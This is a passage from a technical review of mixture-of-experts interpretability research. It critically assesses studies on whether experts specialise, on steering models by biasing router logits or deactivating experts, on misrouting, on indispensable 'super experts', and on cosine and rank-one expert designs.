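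Oikarinen and colleagues tested whether scores fall when descriptions known to be correct are made too broad. They broadened the descriptions by applying them to extra inputs at random. Correlation scores fell in 99.9% of cases when inputs were sampled uniformly, but in only 60% when half of the sample came from the inputs that activated the unit most. F1 passed this test and the opposite one, in which descriptions were made too narrow, but the inputs in those tests weren't selected for high activation.

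Lasy and colleagues' test is closer to ordinary text, but its negative examples are unusual. If their passages are about 32 tokens long, an average expert would run somewhere in nearly all of them, so passages in which it never runs would be rare and atypical. These may differ in subject or style from the positive examples, which would make the two easier for the scorer to tell apart. A harder test would highlight routed and unrouted tokens within the same passage, since the router selects experts separately for each token.

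### Do an expert's features belong together?

Herbst and colleagues conclude that an expert specializes in one fine-grained task, while Lasy and colleagues conclude that an expert serves many unrelated features.

For their most direct evidence, Lasy and colleagues took the 20 most predictive SAE features of each expert and had a language model describe each feature. They converted the descriptions into vectors with a small sentence-embedding model, grouped the vectors into about 50 clusters with k-means, and counted how many clusters each expert's features fell into. If an expert covered one coherent domain, they argue, the answer would be 1. If its features were a random draw from 50 clusters of equal size, the average would be

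$$50\left(1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{50}\right)^{20}\right) \approx 16.6$$

The actual averages were 11.3 for layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 for layer 15 of OLMoE. They interpret this as support for the view that experts are collections of unrelated things, with some remaining coherence.

Neither reference value is quite right. The domain hypothesis does not require a count of 1, because with 50 clusters the features of a purely medical expert could easily fall into separate clusters for diseases, anatomy and drug names. Lasy and colleagues themselves define a domain as a group of similar micro-domains.

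The chance value of 16.6 assumes that the clusters are equally large, which k-means doesn't guarantee. If five of the clusters held 70% of the features and the other 45 shared the rest evenly, 20 random features would fall into about 10.4 clusters, slightly fewer than the real experts' features do. The remaining coherence would then disappear. Shuffling the features between experts and counting the clusters again would give a chance level that accounts for cluster size.

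The count also doesn't reflect how the features are distributed. An expert with ten features in one cluster and one in each of ten others has a clear main subject. It occupies 11 clusters, the same number as an expert with no clear main subject whose features form nine clusters of two and two clusters of one.

Assigning each feature to only one expert may raise the count further. gpt-oss-20b runs four experts per token, so several experts may depend on the same feature. If two experts handled medicine, each medical feature would go to whichever expert had the higher score, and other features would take the missing ones' places in both lists. The test would then make two coherent experts look more mixed than they are.

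The results also depend on the SAE. A larger SAE tends to split a concept into finer features, which can end up in different clusters. These SAEs also read the residual stream before the layer's attention, whereas the router reads it afterwards, so they miss what the attention adds. In layer 16 of gpt-oss-20b, where the SAE reconstructed the vectors worst, a classifier using SAE features predicted routing with a macro-F1 (the average of the experts' F1 scores) of 0.44, while one using the largest raw dimensions of the residual stream reached 0.56. Both used 128 values per token. In the other four layers tested, the SAE features did better.

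As a second piece of evidence, Lasy and colleagues report that this classifier's macro-F1 in layer 20 was 0.28 when they kept only the strongest feature on each token and 0.79 when they kept 128. They infer that routing depends on many distinct concepts. But the strongest feature on a token may have nothing to do with routing, so keeping more features would help even if every expert had a single role.

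The cluster evidence counts against the simplest picture, that an expert's features are all variations on one topic. It is much weaker evidence against task experts, because the embedding model groups descriptions by wording and subject, not by what the expert does. "Closing braces in LaTeX" and "closing brackets in C" describe the same task but could fall into separate mathematics and programming clusters. Lasy and colleagues leave open whether experts group tokens because their content is similar or because they need similar processing.

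Examples with unrelated subjects can still share a function, as one of the failed labels from Herbst and colleagues shows. For expert 5 in layer 11 of OLMoE, 11 of the 20 examples contained "i.e.", and the explainer labelled the expert as completing common abbreviations. The other examples included "An" before "swers", "j" before "ungle", the drive letter "C" before a colon, and "n" before "pr" in a web address. These look like a clear case of superposed specialisation if they are grouped by subject, but in nearly all of them the expert completes a string from its first character or two. Many labels for layer 25 of ERNIE describe similar functions, such as predicting the letters after "j".

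The two accounts could also describe different parts of the same expert's activity. An expert may have one clear task on the few tokens where it contributes most, and a mixture of smaller roles on the rest. To find out, a researcher could sort an expert's tokens into bands by the size of its contribution, write a description from the top band, and test it on each of the other bands with the same share of negative examples. If the score stayed high in the lower bands, the expert would have one task. If the score dropped just below the top band and a RouterInterp description predicted the rest, the researcher would know how much of the expert's total contribution the short label covers.

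## What happens when experts are forced on, removed or swapped

Even if a written description of an expert passes the trigger-target test, researchers still have to intervene on the routing to find out whether the model needs that expert.

They can force an expert on by adding a bias to its router logit, remove an expert, or swap the selected set for another. Take the invented layer with router logits of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0 for experts A to D, where two experts run:

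| Intervention | Experts that run | Gate weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | A and B | 0.73 and 0.27 |
| Add 2.5 to D's logit | A and D | 0.62 and 0.38 |
| Add 8 to D's logit | D and A | 0.99 and 0.01 |
| Skip A's output | B | 0.27 |
| Bar A from selection | B and C | 0.62 and 0.38 |
| Swap B for C | A and C | 0.82 and 0.18 |

Forcing expert D on also turns expert B off, so a change in the output could come from losing B. The size of the bias used to force D on also matters, since a bias of 8 leaves expert A contributing almost nothing. A can be removed either by skipping its output, in which case nothing replaces it, or by barring it from selection, in which case expert C takes its place.

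Forcing on, removing or swapping any expert might disturb the model, so the basic control is to do the same thing to a random expert. But changing a random expert may have little effect, whatever its role, if it rarely runs or its output vectors are short. A stricter control uses an expert with the same selection rate or output norm as the one being studied. An expert that is forced on should also get a gate weight it could receive naturally.

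Researchers also need to choose the experts before seeing the results. *Multilinear Mixture of Experts* (2024) steers a GPT-2-type model with 2,048 experts in every layer by adding an expert's "cluster center" to each token's vector. Four of the experts turned the text to themes such as climate change or police brutality, but the paper acknowledges that these were selected by hand and that many other experts don't steer the text in an interpretable way.

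### Forcing tokens onto an expert path

Athmaram and colleagues forced tokens onto whole expert paths in Qwen3-30B-A3B. They build a path from exemplars, which are tokens that clearly express a concept or role, such as "prayer", "scripture" and "faith" for religion. They record the top-ranked expert for each exemplar in every layer, and the most common one becomes that layer's target $j^*$. They then add a bias $s$ to the target's router logit and leave the others alone:

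$$\tilde{h}_{j} = \begin{cases} h_j + s & \text{if } j = j^* \\ h_j & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The router still chooses the other seven experts. In most experiments, $s$ is 8 and the bias applies in layers 16 to 31. The control applies the same bias to a random path, which has one random expert per layer.

In the colon experiment, Athmaram and colleagues had the model continue text after a type-annotation colon, as in "total:", while steering it onto the clock-time path in layers 8 to 39. The share of digits in the output rose from 0.09 to 0.79, while steering onto the random path lowered it to 0.02. They describe this as a 44-fold increase, but that is relative to the random path. Relative to the unchanged model, the increase is ninefold. The four printed examples, which include "188108824081" and "843.01 in,002", aren't clock times. The path seems to make the model write digits in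 general rather than times specifically.

The concept experiments used 60 neutral English prompts, such as "Let me tell you about", and a religion path built from Chinese tokens. English religion words became 7.1 times as likely as on the random path. Words from a second list, which played no part in building the path, became 12.4 times as likely. Chinese and English words share no tokens, so the effect can't be simple repetition of the tokens used to build the path. It was also larger than the effect of any of 30 other random paths.

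Yet the generated text hardly changed. Athmaram and colleagues suggest that digits in the context make more digits likely, while concept words don't have this effect on themselves. Their evidence for the digits is good. When they steered only the first of 12 generated tokens, the digit share reached 0.21, and when they steered the first four, it reached 0.60. If every steered token had been a digit and the remaining tokens had contained the usual share, the totals would have been only about 0.16 and 0.39 (assuming tokens of equal length). Earlier digits therefore led to some of the later ones.

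Self-reinforcement is only a hypothesis for concepts, and small probabilities could explain the result without it. Steering raised the probability that the next token was a religion word from 0.12% to 0.83%. At that rate, 20 generated tokens would contain an average of 0.17 religion words, so most outputs would contain none even if the steering worked at every step.

### Which concepts respond

Athmaram and colleagues tested nine concepts. Religion words became about 20 times as likely as on the random path, money words 6.3 times and law words 2.4 times, although the held-out list of law words showed no effect. Medicine, nature, food, travel, emotion and time showed no reliable effect. Religion and money had the largest effects throughout, but the ratio for religion was almost three times that in the earlier experiment, so the size of the effect evidently depends on the set-up.

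They tested whether concepts with rarer or more distinctive words are easier to steer, and found a correlation of only 0.11 for both rarity and distinctiveness. With nine concepts, a correlation must be about 0.67 to be significant, so this test could easily have missed a real relationship. A separate prediction failed more clearly. They had preregistered that religion and astronomy would have more distinctive words than two deliberately generic concepts, but they measured the opposite.

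Steering towards one concept and measuring the words of another was a stricter control than the random path, because the random path's experts don't come from any concept's tokens. The religion path multiplied the odds of religion words by about 13 relative to the random path, but the nature path also multiplied them by about 5, while making nature words less likely. Religion words therefore seem easy to promote, and only part of the religion path's effect is specific to religion.

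The effect depends on the middle layers. With the network divided into windows of eight layers, religion steering worked in the two middle windows, where its effect was 3.5 and 8.4 times that of the random path, and had no effect in the others. Forcing the clock-time path in the middle layers gave clock-time tokens a probability of 0.42, compared with less than 0.09 when the path was forced in the early or late layers.

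### The gate-weight problem

Without a bias, a top-ranked expert in this model gets a gate weight of about 0.42. The bias of 8 raises that to about 0.96, which leaves 0.04 for the other seven experts together. Raising the bias from 6 to 8 increased the probability of clock-time tokens from 0.14 to 0.46. The target already ranked first in every steered layer at 6, so the increase came from its larger weight, not from a change in selection.

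Athmaram and colleagues therefore forced the religion experts into the selected set at chosen weights, and ran matched controls at the full bias:

| Religion experts forced on with | Compared with | Ratio for religion words | Ratio for held-out words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight 0.42 | Unchanged model | 3.45 (95% interval 1.44–9.82) | 2.91 (0.76–5.52) |
| Weight 0.42 | Random experts | 3.91 | – |
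| Weight 0.125 | Unchanged model | 0.95 (0.49–1.81) | – |
| Full bias | Experts matched on frequency | 3.7 | 7.4 |
| Full bias | Experts matched on output norm | 6.6 | 1.5 |

At 0.42 there is an effect on the main word list, but its interval is very wide, and the effect on held-out words isn't significant. At 0.125, an equal share among eight experts, the effect disappears.

Even the 0.42 condition isn't quite natural. The researchers set the weights before the layer rescaled them to add up to 1, so the experts received 0.55 in one condition and 0.27 in the other. The effect disappeared at more than twice the average weight of a selected expert. The researchers ran the controls matched on frequency and norm only at the full bias. These controls show that the religion experts push the prediction in a direction that similar experts don't, at least when they have nearly all of the layer's weight.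 How much the religion experts contribute to predictions about religion in ordinary use is still unknown.

### The same method in other models

Athmaram and colleagues repeated the religion test in three more models:

| Model | Active routed experts | Concepts with their own path, out of six | Religion words relative to the random path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 6 | 7.1 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 8 of 64 | 6 | 1.3 |
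| Qwen1.5-MoE | 4 of 60 | 3 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6 of 64 | 5 | 0.2 |

Steering had no detectable effect on DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The researchers think this is because the model's shared experts and fine-grained routing leave no single expert that would concentrate a concept if promoted. They also claim that models with more distinct paths for different concepts respond more to steering, but the table doesn't support this. OLMoE has a separate path for every concept and barely responds, while Qwen1.5-MoE has separate paths for only half of them and responds more.

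Part of the difference comes from how each model computes gate weights. Qwen3's add up to 1 but OLMoE's don't, so the bias raised OLMoE's total routed weight from about 0.4 to 0.98 and amplified the combined output of its routed experts. Under that bias, clock-time steering left the digit share at 0.04. Holding the total weight at its normal level raised the share to 0.28, although only 4 of 40 outputs began with a valid time. Religion words still did no better than in the unchanged model. The researchers applied this correction only to OLMoE, so it is unclear how much of DeepSeek-V2-Lite's null result depends on the weights.

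### Finding experts from paired prompts

Instead of starting from a concept's tokens, a researcher can start from a behaviour. Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation*, studied faithfulness, meaning that a model answers from a document in its prompt even when the document contradicts what it learned in training. They took questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, and ran each one twice, with its Wikipedia passage and without it. For every expert they computed the risk difference:

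$$\Delta_i = p_i^{\text{with}} - p_i^{\text{without}}$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of the question's tokens on which expert $i$ runs. An expert that runs on 30% of them with the passage and 18% without it has a risk difference of 0.12. To make the model more faithful, Fayyaz and colleagues activate the experts with the most positive differences and deactivate those with the most negative ones. They set an activated expert's score slightly above the layer's highest score and a deactivated expert's score slightly below the lowest. In the invented layer, activating D this way would give A and D about half the weight each, so this is much gentler than a bias of 8.

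They mostly turned experts off. For Qwen3 they deactivated 500 of 6,144 experts and activated none, and for Mixtral they deactivated 100 of 256 and activated 10. The table shows accuracy before and after steering, in percent:

| Benchmark | Qwen3-30B-A3B | gpt-oss-120b | OLMoE-1B-7B | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents that contradict one another | 28 → 45 | 74 → 88 | 40 → 45 | 52 → 55 |
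| Answer missing from the document | 47 → 59 | 37 → 43 | 26 → 38 | 49 → 28 |
| Altered facts (FaithEval) | 52 → 57 | 35 → 42 | 68 → 70 | 64 → 68 |
| Altered facts (CF-TriviaQA) | 81 → 85 | 52 → 64 | 82 → 82 | 71 → 79 |
| Altered facts (MQuAKE) | 81 → 97 | 83 → 97 | 97 → 94 | 47 → 74 |
| Ordinary reading comprehension (control) | 95 → 95 | 95 → 98 | 84 → 83 | 95 → 88 |

Across these and two other models, faithfulness improved in 25 of 30 comparisons. Mixtral improved the most, by 27 points on MQuAKE, but it lost 7 points on the control and 21 on questions whose answer was missing from the document. It may simply have become more likely to extract an answer from the document, which helps with altered facts but hurts when the right response is "unanswerable". Qwen3 and gpt-oss-120b improved on both kinds of question, so their results are better evidence of increased faithfulness.

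The pairs also differ in more than whether the answer is available. A question that follows a passage comes later in the prompt and has several hundred words before it, and either difference could change the routing. Putting an irrelevant passage of the same length before the question would control for this. Fayyaz and colleagues also report that steering can make a model's responses safer or less safe, and they compare their chosen experts with random ones only when testing safety.

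The best experts for steering aren't necessarily the most specialised. Fayyaz and colleagues chose experts to deactivate in Qwen3 by risk difference and by log-odds ratio, which measures relative change. Deactivating 500 experts chosen by risk difference raised accuracy on MQuAKE from 81% to 97%, while deactivating 500 chosen by log-odds ratio raised it to 82%. An expert whose rate goes from 40% to 50% has a larger risk difference than one whose rate goes from 0.5% to 5%, even though the second is far more selective. Changing how often a busy expert runs affects more tokens. Relative change is often more informative for a profile, which aims to show what distinguishes an expert.

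Fayyaz and colleagues prefer deactivation because it lets the router choose among the remaining experts, whereas activation forces an expert onto every token, even where it isn't useful. In Qwen3, fluency fell much sooner when they activated experts than when they deactivated them. They also expect load balancing during training to make a model more robust to losing some experts. If so, deactivation is better for steering but worse for finding out what an expert does, because similar experts may compensate for its absence.

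### Swapping the route for a single token

Interventions can also test whether the router's own choices are good. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, had Qwen3-30B-A3B solve hard competition problems from the MATH dataset and kept one correct solution per problem. For each token of a solution, they then tried other routes in the last layer:

1. Take the 32 experts with the highest router logits.
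2. Add random noise to those logits and select the top eight. Repeat this to get 32 alternative routes, each with the same amount of computation as the original.
3. Run the rest of the model with each route, and record the probability it gives to the next token in the correct solution.

They grouped the tokens by the average probability over the 32 alternatives.

| | Confident (above 0.9) | Ambiguous (0.5 to 0.9) | Fragile (0.5 or below) |
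|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens | 78.7% | 14.3% | 6.9% |
| Router's own route is the best of 33 | 51.9% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Probability with the router's own route | 99.6% | 77.9% | 40.2% |
| Probability with the best route | 99.8% | 88.9% | 60.6% |

On fragile tokens, the best alternative beat the router's choice by 20 points. The gap was smaller in earlier layers, at 11.4 points in the first and 12.8 in a middle one. In the last layers, it was 11.8 points for gpt-oss-20b, 24.9 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 20.8 for OLMoE-1B-7B.

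Yoon and colleagues conclude that the router is uninformative on the tokens where its choice matters most. They trace this to training, which measures the loss only for the route that ran. For a selected expert $j$, the gradient of the loss $C$ with respect to its router logit is

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial h_j} = g_j\,\nabla_y C \cdot \big(E_j(x) - y\big)$$

where $y$ is the layer's output. For an unselected expert the gradient is zero, so training gives the router no direct signal that another expert would have done better on that token. Load balancing can't supply one, because it depends on how often experts run and not on how well they predict.

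However, the 20-point gap overstates how bad the routing is, because the experimenters judge routes by the token that came next, which isn't available to the router. Suppose a solution could equally well continue with "So" or "Then". A perfectly good route gives each a probability of 50%. Random changes to the route will raise or lower that figure, and the best of 32 attempts will look much better for whichever word the solution happened to use. That same route would look worse if the solution had used the other word. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that the token that came next may have been a lucky sample.

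Judging by the rankings, the router's choice seems ordinary rather than poor. If all 33 routes were equally good, the router's own would come first 3% of the time and in the top ten 30% of the time. On fragile tokens, it came first 0.8% of the time and in the top ten 36.7% of the time. One would expect this pattern if the router's route were near the middle of the range, with some of the noisy alternatives better and some worse.

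An updated router has to choose without hindsight, which makes it a fairer test. Yoon and colleagues retrained only the last layer's router, less than 0.001% of the model's parameters, on about 2,000 correct solutions. For each token with a high enough loss, they sampled alternatives and took the one with the lowest loss as the preferred route $r^+$, provided it beat the current route $r^-$. They then minimised

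$$-\Delta\,\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(r^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(r^+)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(r^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(r^-)}\right)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are the probabilities that the new and original routers assign to a route, $\Delta$ is the difference in loss between the two routes, and $\beta$ is a constant. This raises the scores of experts that appear only in the better route and lowers the scores of experts that appear only in the worse one.

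Yoon and colleagues tested the updated Qwen3-30B-A3B and gpt-oss-20b on 90 competition problems, using pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts is correct. The new routers did slightly better at most values of K, and the confidence bands did not overlap for some of them. They describe the changes as small and treat them as proof that better routing is possible, not as a practical method.

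A check of where the gain comes from is less encouraging. On the original solutions, the new router's choice ranked first slightly more often on fragile tokens (1.9% instead of 0.6%), but the probability of the correct next token fell from 37.5% to 35.0%. The weighted average probability over all three groups rose from about 89.6% to 89.8%. Training the same router on the same solutions with the ordinary loss would show whether comparing routes helps beyond training on correct answers.

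The result on confident tokens may matter more for expert profiles. On almost four fifths of tokens, the alternative routes gave the right continuation an average probability above 90%. The model could evidently use many different sets of experts for these tokens, so being selected is poor evidence that an expert was necessary.

### Experts the model can't do without

A few experts are the opposite case. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, found some whose removal cripples the model on every kind of text. They removed experts by skipping their outputs whenever the router selected them:

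| Model | Experts removed | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 of 6,144 | 8.70 → 59.86 | 89.6% → 42.4% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2 of 1,782 | 6.31 → 10.75 | 37.8% → 9.8% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 1 of 256 | 3.84 → 6.23 | 57.3% → 24.3% |

Removing the same number of random experts, either from anywhere in the model or from the same layers, changed perplexity by at most 0.02. Removing super experts did more damage when the models had to write long chains of reasoning. Without its three super experts, Qwen3 in thinking mode fell from 88% to 1.4% on a set of mathematics problems and repeated itself until it reached its output limit. Perplexity can greatly understate this kind of loss. Removing 10 experts from DeepSeek-R1 raised its perplexity only from 3.33 to 5.18 but cut its score on the same problems from 97.6% to 4.0%.

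Super experts produce extremely large values in their outputs. Su and colleagues classify an expert as super if the largest value it ever produces is in the top 0.5% of all experts and more than a tenth of the model's maximum, and if it sits in one of the early layers where these values first build up in the residual stream. No other expert produces values large enough to serve as a good size-matched control. In Qwen3, the three super experts reach 744, 540 and 430, and the next expert reaches 63.5.

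The routers give the super experts exceptionally high scores on the first token of the text, whatever it is, and the super experts write huge values into that token's residual stream. These values make attention in later layers concentrate on the token, turning it into an "attention sink". One common explanation is that an attention head's weights have to add up to 1, so when no token is relevant to the head, the weight needs to go somewhere harmless. When Su and colleagues removed the super experts from Qwen3, the first token lost around 90% of its attention.

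These experts are indispensable but don't specialise in any subject. Su and colleagues found the same ones with English web text, Chinese exam questions, mathematics problems and code, and in models before and after fine-tuning. Selection counts would probably miss them, because their crucial work happens on one token per text and barely affects a rate averaged over thousands of tokens. Ranking passages by an expert's largest contribution would show that the contribution is unusually large, but almost any passage could top the list, because every passage has a first token. The top passages would therefore have no shared subject for an explainer model to find.

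### How redundancy can hide a role

The random removals had almost no effect, but that doesn't mean the removed experts did nothing. Suppose two experts each add 3 to the logit of "Tuesday" relative to its only competitor, and nothing else favours either word:

| Experts in place | Lead of "Tuesday" | Probability of "Tuesday" |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 6 | 99.8% |
| One | 3 | 95.3% |
| Neither | 0 | 50% |

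Removing either expert lowers performance by less than 5 percentage points, but removing both lowers it by almost 50. A researcher who removed experts one at a time would conclude that neither matters much. If the router replaced a removed expert with a similar one, even the small drop could disappear.

Athmaram and colleagues tested whether path experts matter in ordinary use by removing one naturally selected target expert from one layer and comparing the effect with that of removing a matched expert that wasn't on the path. Removing the target lowered the probability of religion words by 0.26 percentage points more than removing the control did, with an interval from 0.62 points more to 0.04 points less. For clock times, the correct tokens had a probability of 99.98% before any removal, which left almost no room for a drop to show. The researchers regard the test as inconclusive and suggest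 removing whole paths.

Averages can also hide an expert's role. Engineers often prune experts (remove them permanently) to make a model smaller. Suppose one expert runs on 40% of tokens and removing it raises the loss by 0.05 on each of them, while another runs on 1% of tokens, all in legal contracts, and removing it raises the loss by 0.5 on each. Over general text, the average increase is 0.02 for the first and 0.005 for the second, so pruning by this average would discard the legal expert first. If the pruned model will handle only contracts, the legal expert may be the better one to keep, so pruning for a task can select different experts from pruning for general use.

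*Mosaic Pruning* (2025) compares two ways of cutting Mixtral down to four experts per layer. After a general method called Enumeration Pruning, the same generalist experts dominated in all six domains tested. The paper's own method, designed to preserve a range of functions, left different experts active for different tasks and did 8.92% better on average across four specialised benchmarks. The choice of which experts to keep therefore affects performance on specialised tasks, though the comparison doesn't isolate what any one expert does.

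To test whether the medical expert from the earlier examples has the role its profile suggests, a researcher would have to remove it and measure the damage separately on medical text and on other text. They would also need to compare both results with the damage from removing an expert that is selected about as often and has a similar output norm. If removing the medical expert did no damage, the next step would be to find the experts that replace it on medical tokens and remove those too.

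## Models designed so that routing can be read

Every method described so far starts from a trained model, and ordinary training doesn't reward interpretable experts. Some researchers therefore change the architecture or the training. They have built routers whose scores are easier to inspect, split layers into many more, much smaller experts, and routed each image or document as a whole. The most useful tests of these designs compare them with an ordinary model trained in the same way, because it might be just as easy to interpret.

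### Cosine routing

An ordinary router's logits depend on the lengths of the router vector and the hidden state as well as their directions. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, remove the effect of length. They give each expert a learned vector $a_i$, called a semantic anchor, and score it by

$$r_i = \tau\,\frac{x \cdot a_i}{\lVert x \rVert\,\lVert a_i \rVert}$$

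where $\tau$ is a learned constant that ends up close to 10. Suppose the hidden state is (2, 1), expert A's vector is (1, 0) and B's is (1, 3). The dot products are 2 and 5, so a linear router picks B. The cosine similarities are 0.89 and 0.71, so a cosine router picks A, whose vector points more nearly the same way as the hidden state.

Ternovtsii and Bilak argue that routing tokens by their similarity to anchors makes every routing decision traceable to a similarity score. But a linear router's decisions are also traceable, since anyone with the weights can compute and decompose its logits. Anchors don't come with labels, so a researcher has to look at which tokens lie near an anchor to find out what it stands for. The same check works for the rows of a linear router.

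Their own example shows that a similarity score can account for a routing choice arithmetically without giving a reason that a person would recognise. In the first layer, the word "film" in a sentence about a 1995 release goes mainly to an expert whose top tokens include "film" and "movie", and "December" goes to one for month names. But "1995" goes to an expert whose top tokens are "Tri", "cost" and "red", and "reviews" goes to one whose top tokens are a hyphen, "und" and a percent sign.

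The researchers trained cosine and linear routers with the same recipe on Wikipedia articles, using 256 experts per layer and three random seeds. All the models ended with four active experts per token, but some started with one and others with two. To measure purity, they took each expert's top 20 tokens, turned them into vectors with a separate embedding model, and averaged the similarity between pairs.

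| Router | Active experts during training | Validation perplexity | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1, then 4 | 12.45 | 0.361 |
| Cosine | 1, then 4 | 12.57 | 0.362 |
| Linear | 2, then 4 | 12.57 | 0.325 |
| Cosine | 2, then 4 | 12.52 | 0.326 |

Changing the router moves purity by 0.001, and changing the schedule moves it by 0.036. Ternovtsii and Bilak conclude that the training recipe drives specialisation and the type of router doesn't. Their recipe has other parts as well, including a balancing penalty that acts only when an expert's average routing probability $f_i$ leaves a set range:

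$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\max(0,\,f_{\min}-f_i)^2 + \max(0,\,f_i-f_{\max})^2\Big]$$

All four models used this penalty, so the table supports a conclusion only about the schedule. The schedule may have an effect because an expert running alone has to produce the whole output for its tokens. The error functions that Jacobs and colleagues introduced in 1991 were also meant to make each expert produce the whole output.

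The researchers also had three language models score the top tokens of 2,041 experts for coherence, without showing them which router each expert came from. The cosine experts scored 0.12 to 0.18 points higher on a ten-point scale, which wasn't statistically significant. The language models classified 44–54% of the experts as syntactic and only 18–37% as semantic, so the name "semantic anchor" overstates how semantic the experts are.

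Cosine routing had some measurable advantages. Its routing was about equally spread out in every layer, whereas one layer of the linear model sent most tokens to an almost fixed set of experts. Its experts also had somewhat more concentrated vocabularies. By the researchers' count, cosine routing needs roughly three times as much routing computation, although routing is a small part of the total. Some of that computation is for the lengths of the anchors, which a finished model would need to compute only once.

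### Experts with a single neuron

In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak combine cosine routing with the smallest possible expert:

$$E_i(x) = u_i\,\text{Swish}(v_i \cdot x)$$

A rank-one expert reads the hidden state along one direction, $v_i$, and writes along another fixed direction, $u_i$, so applying the logit lens to $u_i$ gives a single list of words that describes the expert's direct effect. An ordinary expert can promote different words on different inputs, so researchers have to run text through it to see what it does. The model has 1,024 rank-one experts in each of eight layers. One expert's list contains "before", "after", "prior" and "earlier", and another's contains "London", "Paris", "Berlin" and "Rome".

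Ternovtsii and Bilak call these experts monosemantic by construction, but the construction guarantees only that each expert has a single direction, which may still represent several concepts. A rank-one expert is a single neuron with a router in front of it, and neurons in dense models are the standard example of polysemantic units. When they inspected the word lists of all 8,192 experts by hand, they judged about 15% to be clearly monosemantic and 65% moderately polysemantic. Another 12% mostly handled very common tokens and tokeniser artefacts, and 8% mapped one category to another, such as verb stems to endings.

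The researchers tested the clear cases directly by steering the model, which means moving a token's position in the router's space towards the target expert's centroid (its anchor). Steering towards an expert for time words raised the probability of time words on 43 of 44 prompts, with a median increase of 321%. For place names, the median increase was 56%. For six other categories, whose experts the researchers found from the word lists, the increases ranged from 3% (social words) to 71% (emotional words). Steering towards random experts would be a useful control, because Athmaram and colleagues found that even the wrong concept's path can promote religion words.

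They also barred single experts from selection. Barring the time expert lowered the probability of time words by 34%, and barring the place expert lowered the probability of place names by 23%. Barring the experts chosen for numbers and for connectives like "moreover" had almost no effect. The researchers attribute this to the router rarely selecting those experts on the test prompts.

Barring a random expert changed nothing, but this is a weak control. At most 12 of a layer's 1,024 experts run on a token, so a random expert would rarely have run anyway. A stronger control would bar another expert that ran on the same prompt.

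The design compares less favourably with a linear router than the paper's title suggests. The linear version had a perplexity of 32.76, better than the 33.93 and 34.62 of the two cosine versions. It could also be steered, with place names rising by as much as 293%. Time words rose by 107% with the cosine router, but because the categories differ, these figures don't show which router is easier to steer.

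Ternovtsii and Bilak therefore base their case on transparency, arguing that a researcher can read the experts' roles from the centroids without running any text through the model. But the word lists used to identify those roles come from the experts' output vectors, and a rank-one expert has an output vector whichever router selects it. The centroids lie in a separate 64-dimensional space that isn't mapped to the vocabulary, so most of the readability seems to come from making the experts tiny.

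### The "bank" example

To show that routing depends on meaning, Ternovtsii and Bilak compare the word "bank" in "muddy river bank" and "The central bank", and report that it reaches 86% different experts. The model routes each token three times per layer and selects four experts each time. The 86% is 1 minus the Jaccard similarity, which can take only five values when each set has four members:

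| Experts shared, out of 4 | Jaccard similarity | "Different experts" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 1 | 14.3% | 86% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 67% |
| 3 | 60% | 40% |
| 4 | 100% | 0% |

The two contexts shared one of their four experts at each of the first two steps and two of four at the third. The 86% figure is less precise than it looks, because one more shared expert would have made it 67%.

It is also unclear whether the overlap is low. Two random sets of four from 1,024 experts would share 0.016 experts on average, so sharing one is about 64 times the chance level. Uneven load would raise that chance level, but the result could still be evidence that the router responds strongly to the word itself. The test lacks a comparison pair with the same sense, such as "muddy river bank" and "grassy river bank". If those also shared only one expert in four, the change of meaning would not explain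 the difference in routing. The test also covers only one pair of contexts for one word, whereas Olson and colleagues used about 1,000 sentence pairs and found a small average effect.

The paper has better evidence for a related claim, that the router responds to more than how common a word is. In 15 pairs of function and content words with similar frequencies, the router separated the two classes in every layer.

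### Many small experts

*Multilinear Mixture of Experts*, the source of the GPT-2-type model with hand-picked steering examples, reaches large numbers of experts by having them share parameters. Each expert $n$ has a weight matrix $W_n$, and the layer blends all of them:

$$y = \sum_{n=1}^{N} a_n\,W_n\,z, \qquad W_n = \sum_{r=1}^{R} c_{nr}\,q_r\,p_r^{\top}$$

Here $z$ is the input, and the coefficients $a_n$ come from a function that sets many of them to exactly zero, so the model needs no top-k cut. The layer stores $R$ pairs of vectors, $p_r$ and $q_r$, and the amount $c_{nr}$ of each pair that expert $n$ uses, instead of the full matrices. For 1,024 experts with 768 inputs and 1,000 outputs, separate matrices would need 786 million parameters, while the shared version with $R = 512$ needs 1.4 million.

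The researchers tested specialisation on image classifiers, where every image has one of 1,000 labels. They set one expert's matrix to zero at a time and recorded the share of accuracy that each class lost, $d_c$. The expert's class-level polysemanticity is the distance between this list of losses and a perfect pattern, in which the most affected class loses everything and the others lose nothing:

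$$p = \lVert d - e_{c^*} \rVert_2$$

where $e_{c^*}$ has a 1 for the most affected class and zeros elsewhere. The average score fell steadily as the number of experts rose from 32 to 1,024, for two different pretrained image models. This is stronger evidence than a list of images that activate an expert, because it comes from removing the expert. However, the score mixes two things:

| Effect of removing the expert | Score |
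|---|---|
| One class loses all its accuracy | 0 |
| One class loses half its accuracy | 0.5 |
| One class loses 2% of its accuracy | 0.98 |
| Two classes lose all their accuracy | 1 |
| 31 classes lose all their accuracy | 5.5 |

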